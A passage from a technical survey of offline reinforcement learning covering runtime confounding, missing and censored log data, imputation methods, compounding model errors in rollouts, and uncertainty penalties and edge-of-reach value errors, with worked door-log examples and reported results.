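Sometimes a policy can't use a recorded variable as input for legal, ethical or cost reasons. For example, a hospital's past records may include laboratory results or patients' income, but its decision tool may not have access to them. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study this case over a sequence of decisions in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*. Analysts often delete the variable from the log so that the policy trains on the same inputs it will have in use. If the variable influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes, deleting it introduces confounding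 that the analyst could have corrected with the complete log.

Suppose the log does record cards, and 90% of the visitors with a card try door A, as do 10% of those without. Of 100 visitors, 50 have a card, so the log has 45 successful attempts and 5 refusals. Deleting the card column leaves a success rate of 0.9. Kim and colleagues instead weight each step by

π_new(action | information available in use) / π_log(action | everything in the log).

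For a policy that always tries the door, each success has a weight of 1/0.9 and each refusal a weight of 1/0.1. The weights in each group then add up to 50, which gives the correct success rate of 0.5. The analyst needs to see the cards to calculate these weights, although the new policy can act without seeing them.

The method assumes that the log includes everything that influenced both decisions and outcomes, and that every action had some minimum probability in every recorded situation. It fails for the building at the start of this section even if the log records who had a card, because visitors without cards never try the door, so the weight for trying it would be 1/0. Over several steps, the weights multiply and can vary as widely as those in the previous section. Kim and colleagues combine the weights with a model of future rewards, so that accurate weights can partly compensate for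 errors in the model, and vice versa.

Correct weights can't replace the missing information. If an opening earns 1, a refusal earns −1 and leaving earns 0, a policy that sees the card can earn 0.5 per visitor, while one that doesn't can earn at most 0. Kim and colleagues call this difference the irreducible gap. They can estimate the gap because the log contains the variable.

In synthetic data with 8,000 trajectories of five steps, policies learned without the withheld variables got worse as confounding increased, and the 95% confidence intervals for their value missed the true value far too often. The corrected method's results stayed close to those of a learner with full information. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, the corrected and uncorrected methods learned policies of similar value. Giving the policy the disease subtype raised its value by 6.05 (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53),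 while the other five withheld variables added almost nothing. In that case, collecting the subtype would help more than correcting the bias.

### Tests in language models

Recent evidence from language models comes largely from on-policy self-distillation, a training method in which a "student" writes an answer and a "teacher", the same model with a reference solution in its context, predicts each next token of that answer. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, although the student can't see the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under one common training objective, the student can at best match the average of the teacher's predictions over the solutions the teacher might have seen.

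Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, counted how often student models asserted an unsupported answer and then reasoned as if they already knew it. Across five sizes of the Qwen3 model, training raised this from 13 to 37 cases per 10,000 answers, while average accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. When the researchers also gave the student a complete answer during training, so that neither side had an information advantage, these cases were 45% less frequent late in training and accuracy was 6.2 points higher. This is good evidence that the mismatch in information matters. But 37 cases in 10,000 are too few to explain a six-point loss of accuracy, so either the mismatch also does harm that this count misses or something else contributes.

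Other experiments suggest that the harm depends on the model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that one reasoning model got worse under every condition tested, including one where the teacher saw the solution to an unrelated problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a case in which the same extra information harmed models that reason at length but helped models trained to follow instructions.

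Tests of language models as agents show behaviour like that in the bandit example, but they don't isolate a hidden variable. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models bandit histories in which one action appeared repeatedly. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own outputs reduced the rate from 70% to 35% for actions repeated at most ten times. These results fit the account of false evidence, but a tendency to copy from the context would produce the same results.

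Retraining can also cause problems. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that language models trained on bandit tasks performed better on average than models without that training, but were more likely to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total. The more errors the researchers inserted into a model's earlier answers, the more new errors it made. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not. The context contained all the necessary numbers, so confounding in the task can't explain the result.

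To treat its own actions as interventions, a language model must distinguish its own text from text written by others. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models can do this after training as assistants. The entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was three to four times lower when they continued their own text than when they continued other text. Models without that training had almost the same entropy when reading their own answers as when reading other models' answers. A model could be more certain after its own text because it has settled on a plan or because it wrongly treats that text as evidence, and entropy alone can't distinguish the two.

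## Lost entries and trajectories that end early

A model can still learn from a hospital chart that lacks some heart-rate readings, but the reason they are missing determines whether the remaining readings fairly represent them.

### Why a value goes missing

Wendland and colleagues adapt a classification that the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 1976. In their missingness-MDP, the state consists of several features, such as heart rate and temperature. At each step, a "missingness function" gives the probability of each pattern of missing values. The values that appear are always correct.

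Data are missing completely at random if each pattern of blanks has the same probability in every state, as when a loosely attached thermometer fails equally often at every temperature. Data are missing at random, a confusing name, if the probability of a pattern depends only on the values that remain visible. For example, heart rate may go missing more often when the recorded temperature is high. All other data are missing not at random, such as readings from a thermometer that fails more often at high temperatures. This last case is also called self-censoring because the lost value affects its own chance of loss.

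If data are missing at random, a blank entry is equally likely under every state that fits the visible values, so its probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. An observer can then update a belief about the state without knowing how often sensors fail. Planning still requires the failure rate, because it involves predicting how often future readings will be missing. If data are missing not at random, the blank itself is evidence about the state. For example, if the building's log loses only refusals, a blank at door A means that A refused.

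### Learning how values go missing

Wendland and colleagues prove that, for several kinds of missing data, it is possible to learn from histories alone how observations depend on the hidden state. No method can do this for partially observable environments in general.

| Type of loss | Patient example | Can histories reveal the probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | The thermometer fails equally often at every temperature | Yes |
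| At random, depending only on features that never go missing | Heart rate goes missing more often at high temperatures, and temperature always appears | Yes |
| Not at random, but no feature affects its own loss | The same, except that temperature sometimes goes missing too | Yes, if features go missing independently of one another and every value has some chance of appearing |
| Not at random, with self-censoring | The thermometer fails more often at high temperatures | No guarantee |

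In the third case, the method takes the steps with a recorded temperature and counts how often heart rate is blank at each temperature. Because the two losses are independent, heart rate is missing just as often at steps where the temperature is blank.

The resulting guarantee is called "probably approximately correct". For any tolerance ε and any confidence δ below 1, a large enough set of histories gives estimates that are all within ε of the true probabilities, with probability at least δ. For a single probability, the bound in the proof asks for

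ln(2/(1 − δ)) / (2ε²)

relevant observations, or 738 for a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%. (The published proof divides δ among the separate estimates. It should divide the permitted failure probability, 1 − δ, but the theorem survives that change.) A second theorem says that a policy computed from good enough estimates earns almost as much as the best policy. Wendland and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a very large number of samples in practice.

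Both theorems assume that the transition function is already known. This matters because an incomplete log may not contain enough information to learn it. Suppose 100 attempts at door A leave 50 openings, 10 refusals and 40 blanks in the log. The door may open half the time, with four fifths of the refusals missing from the log, or it may open five times in six, with 40% of all replies missing. Both explanations fit the log equally well, so telling them apart requires knowing from another source how often the door opens.

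The experiments used two simulated tasks: treating a patient in intensive care and chasing a partly hidden prey. When the assumption about the type of loss was correct, the estimates approached the true probabilities and the policies approached the best possible one. In the prey task, when data were missing completely at random, the simplest method needed only 100 observations. Methods that assumed a more general type of loss than necessary needed more data. Wrong assumptions caused errors that more data did not remove. For example, the prey's two coordinates always went missing together, so the method that treats losses as independent never estimated their probabilities well. In the patient task with self-censoring, the policy came close to the best one, although no theorem covers that case.

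The policies also clearly outperformed two standard methods, PPO and POMCP, but the comparison is uneven because these methods could access the transition function only through simulation.

### How a damaged log creates false transitions

Most people who use a log have to learn the transitions from it, and how they handle gaps can add steps that never happened.

Suppose a camera records a visitor's position once a second as 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres, and nobody in the building moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the second row is lost and the remaining rows are read as consecutive, the visitor seems to move 3 metres in one second, which is faster than anyone in the building moves. If each row has a 10% chance of being lost, one in ten of the apparent steps skips at least one row. With time stamps, an analyst could find and discard these false steps. But if 30% of the rows are missing,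 only 0.7², or 49%, of the true steps still have both ends. Only 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, of sequences of twenty rows are complete, which is a serious problem for a model that needs long histories.

Filling the gap can be just as harmful. If the analyst copies the last recorded position, the visitor seems to stand still for a second and then move at twice the real speed. If visitors use two parallel corridors and the analyst fills in the average position, that position is inside the wall between them. Chasalow, Wu and Murphy (2025), in *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL*, warn that copying the last value of each coordinate separately can also create impossible states. Suppose a corridor runs east and then turns north. A visitor's last complete record is at (2, 0). The next position, (3, 0), is missing, and only the second coordinate remains of the one after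 that, (3, 1). Copying the first coordinate from (2, 0) gives (2, 1), which is not in the corridor.

A third kind of damage occurs when a record stops before the process it describes, which statisticians call dropout or censoring. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) examine hospital data on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Patients who died had shorter trajectories and higher scores for organ failure, so the later steps come mostly from healthier patients. A model trained on these data may predict recovery too often, because the worst endings are missing.

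Not all dropout has this effect. If the building's computer closes every file at six o'clock, the cutoff doesn't depend on whether door B would have opened. The logged attempts are still a fair sample as long as late visitors are like earlier ones.

### Weighting the records that survive

Selective loss biases even a simple average. In the first explanation of the door log, 50 of 100 attempts succeed and 50 are refused, but four fifths of the refusals are missing from the log. The remaining 50 openings and 10 refusals give an estimated opening rate of 50/60, or about 0.83, instead of the true 0.5.

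Each refusal had a probability of 1/5 of surviving, so each surviving refusal stands for five. Giving each one a weight of 5 restores the correct rate:

50 / (50 + 10 × 5) = 1/2.

This method, inverse-probability weighting, resembles the weighting for a change of policy, but it corrects for what happened to the records after the visitors made their choices.

The analyst has to know or estimate the survival probability of 1/5. Without it, the analyst can't rule out that the 40 blanks are all openings or all refusals, so the share of successful attempts could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. If the losses leave no blanks, the analyst may not know that there were 100 attempts. Large weights also magnify chance differences. The number of surviving refusals could easily be 7 or 13 instead of 10, and the weighted estimate would then be 0.59 or 0.43. If the log loses every refusal, weighting the surviving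 entries can't account for them.

Selective loss does much less harm when the history determines the outcome. If the log also shows who has a card, all surviving attempts by visitors without cards are still refusals, so their estimated opening rate is still correctly zero. Wang and colleagues make the general point that if the current state and action fully determine what follows, the loss can't depend on anything else about the outcome. Selective loss is therefore most harmful when the log also omits a variable that affects the outcome.

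### Patients who leave early

Wang and colleagues study records in which everything after dropout is missing. They prove that ordinary estimates of a policy's value remain correct, given enough data, if the chance of dropping out depends only on the recorded past. If it also depends on the next state or reward, which is called informative dropout, the estimates can be biased.

Their estimator gives each surviving step a weight of

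1 / (1 − λ),

where λ is the probability of dropping out at that step. In informative dropout, λ depends on the next state and reward, which are missing for exactly the patients who left. An analyst therefore can't estimate λ by simply comparing those who left with those who stayed.

The solution uses a "shadow variable", a recorded quantity that is related to the outcome but, given the outcome, doesn't affect whether an entry is lost. Suppose the building's log always shows whether a visitor is staff or a guest, and staff are more likely to have cards. The log loses four fifths of the refusals in both groups.

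| Visitors | Attempts | Openings in the log | Refusals in the log | Lost replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 50 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Guests | 50 | 10 | 8 | 32 |

Let u be the weight for an opening and v the weight for a refusal. The weighted records in each group should add up to the number of attempts:

40u + 2v = 50

10u + 8v = 50.

The only solution is u = 1 and v = 5, so the analyst finds the correct weights without seeing any of the lost replies. If staff and guests had the same opening rate, the two equations would be identical and would not determine the weights. If the computer lost refusals to guests more often than refusals to staff, the equations would give the wrong weights. The analyst can't use the log to check that the computer loses both kinds of refusal at the same rate, so they have to justify this assumption from knowledge of how the computer works.

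Wang and colleagues first tested their estimator on simulated data where a higher reward made dropout more likely. The table shows the results for 1,000 trajectories of up to ten steps, averaged over 250 repetitions.

| What dropout depends on | Estimator | Average error | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | Unweighted | −0.04 | 96.8% |
| Recorded past | Unweighted | −0.03 | 94.4% |
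| Next reward | Unweighted | −0.61 | 82.0% |
| Next reward | Weighted | −0.02 | 94.0% |

With 500 trajectories, 90.4% of the unweighted intervals contained the true value under informative dropout. Doubling the data reduced this to 82.0%, because the intervals became narrower but stayed centred on the wrong value.

The researchers then took 4,490 complete trajectories of sepsis patients and removed later steps using a rule they had chosen. For four treatment policies, the unweighted estimates were 0.57 to 0.72 below those from the complete data, while the weighted estimates were within 0.09. This agrees with the simulation, but it is weaker evidence because the intervals were so wide that even those for the unweighted estimates contained the complete-data estimates.

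In the original sepsis data, about 72% of patients lacked a complete record for the period studied, mostly because they left intensive care early. Those patients were probably healthier, so dropout removes good outcomes from the data. As expected, the weights raised the estimates for all four policies, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, much less than the standard errors of 0.33 to 0.61. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. Nobody knows the true dropout probabilities, so we can't tell from these data whether the correction was right.

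### Missing rewards

Sometimes the states are complete but rewards are missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives the example of patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because their symptoms have got worse. Their laboratory results still enter the record. The method uses these results, which form the next state, as the shadow variable, so it doesn't need an additional one.

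Instead of estimating the probability of a loss, the method looks for a "bridge function" b that turns the next state into a stand-in for the reward. The stand-in must be right on average for each true reward:

E[b(state, action, next state) | reward, state, action] = reward.

Suppose an opening at door A earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. A motion sensor behind the door detects movement after 90% of openings and, because of other people, after 10% of refusals. The bridge values for "movement" and "no movement", x and y, must satisfy

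0.9x + 0.1y = 1

0.1x + 0.9y = 0,

which gives x = 1.125 and y = −0.125. The analyst can estimate the 90% and the 10% from the surviving replies, because the sensor's reading doesn't affect whether the log loses a reply. Among the 40 lost refusals, the sensor detects movement 4 times on average. The filled-in rewards then add up to 4 × 1.125 − 36 × 0.125 = 0, as they should, and the average reward over all 100 attempts is 0.5.

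No attempt can earn 1.125 or −0.125. The values the bridge fills in are individually impossible but have the right average, so the bridge is suitable for estimating a policy's value but not for producing realistic records.

The method requires that, given the current state, action and reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward went missing. Every reward must have some chance of appearing in the log, and the next state must contain enough information to distinguish the possible rewards. If the sensor detected movement equally often after openings and refusals, the two equations would contradict each other.

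In simulations with about 20%, 40% and 80% of rewards missing, Wei and colleagues found that their method had the smallest average squared error at every sample size from 64 to 2,048 trajectories. The errors of methods that ignored the selective loss of rewards stopped shrinking as the data grew. The errors also stopped shrinking for an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' weights, which were designed for dropout rather than occasional missing rewards.

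Wei and colleagues also deleted 20% to 80% of the rewards in the records of 13,943 sepsis patients. Their estimates stayed close to those made with the complete rewards, while the errors of the other methods grew. But this test is easier than most real cases. The reward was the fall in a patient's organ-failure score from one step to the next, and the recorded state includes that score, so every deleted reward can be calculated exactly once the next state is known. A questionnaire answer is much harder to infer from laboratory results.

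### Wrong actions and missing context

An entry can also be wrong. Suppose 10 in every 100 "collected card" entries belong to visitors who walked past the desk without collecting one. The log then contains visits in which someone collects a card and door A refuses, although no such visit happened. A model fitted to this log assigns the refusal a probability of 0.1 after a history that makes it impossible, and more data with the same error rate won't change that.

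Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, study this problem in medical records, where the treatment on the chart may differ from the one the patient received. They treat the recorded action, the reward and the next state as three clues to the true action. The data determine the value of a policy that controls the true action if each clue depends on that action, the clues are independent of one another given the state and the true action, and the recorded action is more informative than a guess. The independence condition could fail if, for example, overworked staff make more charting mistakes and also give worse care, and the recorded state doesn't show how busy the ward is.

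An analyst may want to know how much information is missing when the decision-maker saw something that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who always give treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the data omit blood pressure, a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes.

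One method for detecting missing information first finds the rewards that best explain the experts' decisions, using only the recorded observations. It then holds those rewards fixed and finds the smallest adjustment to each trajectory's rewards that makes the decisions look nearly optimal. A large adjustment suggests that important information is missing, but the method doesn't recover that information. It also assumes that the experts decided well, so it would treat a doctor's real mistakes as signs of missing information.

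### Filling the gaps

Repair methods try to replace the lost entries. A common one, multiple imputation, makes several copies of the data, fills the gaps in each with random draws from a fitted model, analyses each copy and combines the results. Differences between the copies show how much uncertainty the gaps cause.

Random draws avoid the impossible averages described above, but they don't correct selective loss on their own. If an analyst fits a model to the 60 surviving replies at door A and uses it to fill the 40 blanks, about 33 of the blanks become openings. The completed log has about 83 openings in 100 attempts, the same wrong rate as before.

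A draw can also be impossible given the entries around it. Suppose the log omits the desk, half the visitors have cards, A's reply is blank and B refused. A draw based only on earlier entries fills in "A opened" half the time, creating a visit that could never happen. A draw that also uses B's reply always fills in "A refused". This requires looking ahead, which is possible with a complete file but not for an agent that has to act immediately.

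Chasalow and colleagues study such an agent. It keeps several parallel versions of the past, each with its own guesses for the missing values, and counts each guess as only a fraction of a real observation. The agent can learn transitions from complete records alone, which wastes the partial ones. It can also learn from its guesses, but then its model can seem to gain support from data that it generated itself. The researchers compared the agents' performance in a small grid world and found preliminary evidence that keeping several versions of the past works better than keeping one. Performance is an indirect test of the guesses, because an agent can do well even if some of its filled-in states are impossible.

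*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs fixed logs with two diffusion models. The first detects entries that look damaged. The second learns from the remaining entries and replaces the damaged ones. Each model processes an entry together with the five steps on either side. In a separate test, detection and repair improved as the number of neighbouring steps on each side increased from zero to three.

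To test the method on missing data, the researchers set 30% of the actions in three robot datasets to zero. The table gives the average scores of policies trained on each version of the data.

| Simulated robot | Damaged data | Repaired data | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.8 | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| Hopper | 14.0 | 45.5 | 81.8 |
| Walker2d | 7.2 | 32.7 | 59.9 |

The repair recovered 78% of the lost score for HalfCheetah and slightly less than half for the other two. These scores measure only return, not whether the repaired actions fit the recorded movements. The actions were removed at random, so the test didn't cover selective loss.

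In other experiments, Liu and colleagues added noise to the states and measured the average squared difference between the repaired data and the clean data. This measure comes closer to testing whether the states are valid, but a robot's foot could still be below the floor even when the average difference is small. When they instead deleted exactly the noisy entries, the learning algorithms' performance still did not fully recover, especially with small datasets, and methods that learn from whole sequences failed on the broken trajectories.

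Another approach leaves the log unchanged and trains the policy to handle gaps during deployment. *OnDeFog* (Yotsufuji, Nishihara and colleagues, 2026) builds on DeFog, an earlier method that hides some states during training and repeats the previous state in their place. DeFog also gives the network the number of steps since the last real observation. Without this count, a repeated state would look like a robot standing still. DeFog needs an undamaged log because it creates the gaps itself. OnDeFog adds training in the real environment, which isn't possible with only a fixed log.

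Yotsufuji and colleagues tested their policies on the same three robots with 0% to 90% of observations missing and measured only return. As more observations went missing, OnDeFog's performance fell more slowly than that of a similar method without this training. When few observations were missing, OnDeFog did about as well or slightly worse, probably because it had trained with at least half of the observations hidden.

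## Simulated trajectories that drift away from the data

A gap in the log can make a single prediction wrong, but planners rely on rollouts, where each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing an impossible step each time, whatever came before. The share of 100-step rollouts that contain at least one impossible step is then

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

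If each step independently has a 1% chance of being impossible, about 10% of 10-step rollouts and 99% of 500-step rollouts contain at least one impossible step. To keep that share at 5% for 100-step rollouts, the chance per step would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000.

### From wrong steps to a wrong return

A planner compares policies by their predicted return, the total reward over a rollout. The simulation lemma bounds the error in that prediction. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the tightest form of this bound by tracking how much of the model's predicted state distribution still overlaps with the true one.

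Let e be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, in any state. The probability on impossible outcomes, I, is part of this share, so a model with an I of 0.01 somewhere has an e of at least 0.01. After one step, the true and predicted distributions overlap by at least 1 − e. Each further step preserves at least a share 1 − e of the overlap that was left, so after t steps the overlap is at least

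(1 − e)^t.

If every reward is between 0 and 1 and the model predicts rewards correctly, the expected reward at step t can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − e)^t. Adding this up over 100 steps with e = 0.01 gives a maximum error of 36.6 in a return that can't exceed 100.

Many methods also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The largest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ), and the maximum error is

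1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

The original lemma gives γe/(1 − γ)² instead. The table compares the two for γ = 0.99, where the return can't exceed 100.

| Misplaced probability per step, e | Maximum error, original lemma | Maximum error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The original lemma adds an error of size e at every step, even after all the probability is in the wrong place, so its bound is useless for long rollouts unless the model is very accurate.

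Lobel and Parr's bound is exact for some environments. In their example, an agent stays in one state forever and earns 1 per step, but the model predicts a chance e per step of moving to a state where it earns nothing. That move is impossible in the true environment, and it accounts for the whole error.

When a planner picks the policy with the highest return in the model, the loss can be twice the maximum error in the model's return estimates, because the model may underestimate the best policy's return by that error and overestimate the chosen policy's return by the same amount.

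Both versions of the lemma require the model to be accurate in every state and for every action, which an incomplete log can't guarantee. If everyone in the door log collected a card, e could be 1 for a visitor who walks past the desk. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another version of the lemma, with a separate term for how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy.

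### How planning finds the errors

Suppose a model of a building is right about 99 of its 100 corridors but predicts a passage through a solid wall in the other. A visitor who picks corridors at random will encounter this error only 1% of the time. But if the passage would be a shortcut, the planner will choose it every time, so the error will affect all of its rollouts. Researchers call this model exploitation.

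The model can overestimate the return of the policy it ranks highest even when its errors have no overall bias. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the model's estimate of each return is off by an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 12.5 too high on average. With 1,000 policies it will be about 16 too high, so searching more policies makes the overestimate larger.

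Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced policies whose returns a learned model overestimated. They trained policies without any safeguard inside learned models of simulated robots, then compared the returns in the model with those in the true simulator. They kept the five policies that the model overestimated most and used them to generate rollouts. At each step of these rollouts, they loaded the model's state and action into the true simulator and recorded what should have happened next.

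### Errors in spikes

The errors along these rollouts came in spikes rather than growing steadily, and after a spike a rollout could return to valid states and accurate predictions. The error didn't necessarily increase as the rollout moved away from the logged data. Lu and colleagues conclude that lengthening a rollout mainly gives large errors more chances to occur.

Recovery greatly affects how much of a rollout is usable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per step of entering an invalid state and a 50% chance per step of leaving it. In the long run, only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 2%, of its states are invalid. But 63% of 100-step rollouts contain at least one impossible step, because recovery doesn't change the chance of a first failure.

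A valid state can still be the wrong one, however. A simulated visitor who passes through a wall may reappear in an ordinary corridor, where every later prediction is accurate. No real visitor could follow that route to collect a reward at the end of it. Lu and colleagues' test can't detect this error because it restarts from the model's own state at each step. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured the distance between a rollout and the true trajectory from the same start. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, that distance rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 over the first ten steps. The two results are compatible, since a few wrong steps can permanently separate a rollout from the true trajectory.

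### Two uses of uncertainty

To avoid these errors, a planner must estimate where they are likely. The usual method is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same log but start from different random initial weights. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix C that describes the spread of outcomes. Training brings the means close together where the log has many records, but not necessarily where it has few, so disagreement among the means suggests that the data do not support a prediction.

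Two methods from 2020 use an ensemble to make the planner pessimistic. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward. In the form that Lu and colleagues give, the planner maximises

r(s, a) − λ × maxᵢ ‖Cᵢ(s, a)‖,

where the double bars measure the overall size of the matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is the largest scatter that any network predicts, so it doesn't measure disagreement directly.

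MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, uses the largest distance between any two predicted means:

d(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖.

If d is above a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial halt state with a large negative reward and never leaves it.

Suppose the model of the building predicts a reward of 10 for a visitor who collects a card and 11 for one who walks past the desk, with uncertainties of 0 and 0.5. With λ = 1, MOPO's penalty lowers the value of walking past to 10.5, so its planner still chooses to walk past. With λ = 5, the value falls to 8.5, and the planner chooses to collect a card. MOReL also chooses to collect a card if its threshold is below 0.5. Because the two buildings' logs are identical, both methods make the same choice in the second building, where the doors are unlocked and walking past would be better.

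The best settings vary widely between logs. Lu and colleagues tuned the type of penalty, the value of λ, the number of networks and the length of rollouts for each of twelve logs from D4RL, a benchmark collection in which random behaviour scores 0 and expert behaviour scores 100. The average score rose from 34.2 for their copy of MOPO to 65.2. The chosen rollouts were 5 to 47 steps long, whereas MOPO's designers had considered only 1 or 5 steps. An offline user can't usually test so many settings, so a more realistic result is the average of 49.0 they got using the same settings for every log, including 20-step rollouts and a rule that adjusts λ automatically.

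### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Agreement can mislead, as in the earlier small model of the door, which has the score b + wc and a log of cardholders. Training never changes b − w, which stays at its starting value, d. Once b + w reaches 5, the score for a visitor without a card is b = (5 + d)/2.

If every member of an ensemble starts with d between −0.2 and 0.2, they all give "opens" a probability between 0.92 and 0.93 for this visitor, although the true probability is zero. If the starting values of d range from −10 to 10, the predictions range from 0.08 to 0.999. The log is the same in both cases, so the disagreement reflects how the programmer chose the starting values.

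Adding more networks doesn't help when the log is confounded. For example, if only cardholders try door A and the log omits the desk, every network learns from plenty of data that door A always opens.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, ensembles detected wrong predictions better than they detected distance from the data. The best simple measure combined the disagreement among the networks with the scatter they predicted. When the researchers compared a step from the worst 10% of prediction errors with one from the rest, this measure was higher for the step with the larger error 90% of the time. When they instead compared a step from the 10% farthest from the logged data with one from the rest, it was higher for the more distant step 79% of the time. The networks could predict little uncertainty far from the data, and in some cases their predictions there were accurate. Such predictions are useful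 to a planner, which needs accurate predictions for new behaviour.

Uncertainty tracked error less closely for HalfCheetah when a policy had exploited the model. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when ranking the steps by either gives the same order, was 0.82 on logs from other policies but 0.61 on the exploitative rollouts. For another robot, Hopper, the correlation was 0.79 in both tests.

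### What the penalties repair

Penalties clearly raise benchmark scores, but researchers disagree about why. The dispute concerns the way a policy learns from short rollouts.

Most of these methods train a value network Q, which estimates the future reward for taking action a in state s. After a simulated step to state s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate towards a target:

Q(s, a) → r + γ Q(s′, a′),

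where a′ is the action the policy would take next. Using one estimate to correct another like this is called bootstrapping. It allows rollouts to stop after a few steps, before model errors build up, because Q(s′, a′) stands in for the rest of the trajectory.

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, eliminated model errors by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, and changed nothing else. Penalties based on model uncertainty became zero, and scores collapsed on most of the logs. If wrong predictions were the only problem, losing those penalties should have done no harm.

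Their explanation is that short rollouts end in states whose values are never trained. Suppose the log has visitors at every metre from 0 to 10 along a corridor. Each rollout starts at one of these positions and lasts five steps of at most one metre each. A rollout can reach 14 metres after four steps and then take an action there. It can reach 15 metres only on the last step, so position 15 appears in the training data as a next state s′, but never as a state s whose value is trained.

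Sims and colleagues call such a state "edge-of-reach". For rollouts of k steps from the logged states, it is a state that some policy can reach at step k but no policy can reach at any earlier step. (When outcomes are random, the definition allows a tiny probability of reaching it earlier.)

Suppose the network happens to start with a value of 50 at position 15, although the corridor has no rewards and the true value is therefore zero. With γ = 0.99, the value at position 14 becomes 49.5, and after a few more updates the value at position 10 is 0.99^5 × 50, or about 47.5. The policy now heads for position 15 because the values are highest in that direction.

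The error can also grow. A network uses the same parameters for all positions, so raising the value at position 14 may also raise the value at position 15. If an increase of 1 at position 14 causes an increase of 1.02 at position 15, the next increase at position 14 is 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. Each increase is then slightly larger than the one before, and the values rise without limit.

### Evidence for the edge-of-reach explanation

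Sims and colleagues first reproduced the failure in a simple environment, where a point moves around a plane by adding its action to its position. Rollouts used an exact dynamics model, started in a small square, and lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training, and then the policy began heading toward places it had never visited. After about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states, the values exploded, and the final policy's behavior was completely unrelated to the reward.

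The researchers then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at the edge-of-reach states. This changed only 0.4% of the states in training, yet the policy learned successfully. Because nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the failure in this environment.

Value estimates on the benchmark also grew too large for wrong rewards to explain. In one case they passed 10^10. With γ = 0.99, that would require rewards of about 10^8 per step, but the average reward in the learned model was 3.96, the same as under the true dynamics.

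The remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

Qⁿ(s, a) → r + γ minᵢ Qⁱ(s′, a′).

The networks give similar values for states they are trained on and different values for edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the value mainly for the edge-of-reach states. Ten networks were enough for all but one of the logs, and an extra training term kept the networks from becoming too similar. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE, a strong method that penalises disagreement about the target value. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" logs come from that policy's earlier training, and "medium-expert" logs combine medium and expert data.

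| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
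| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

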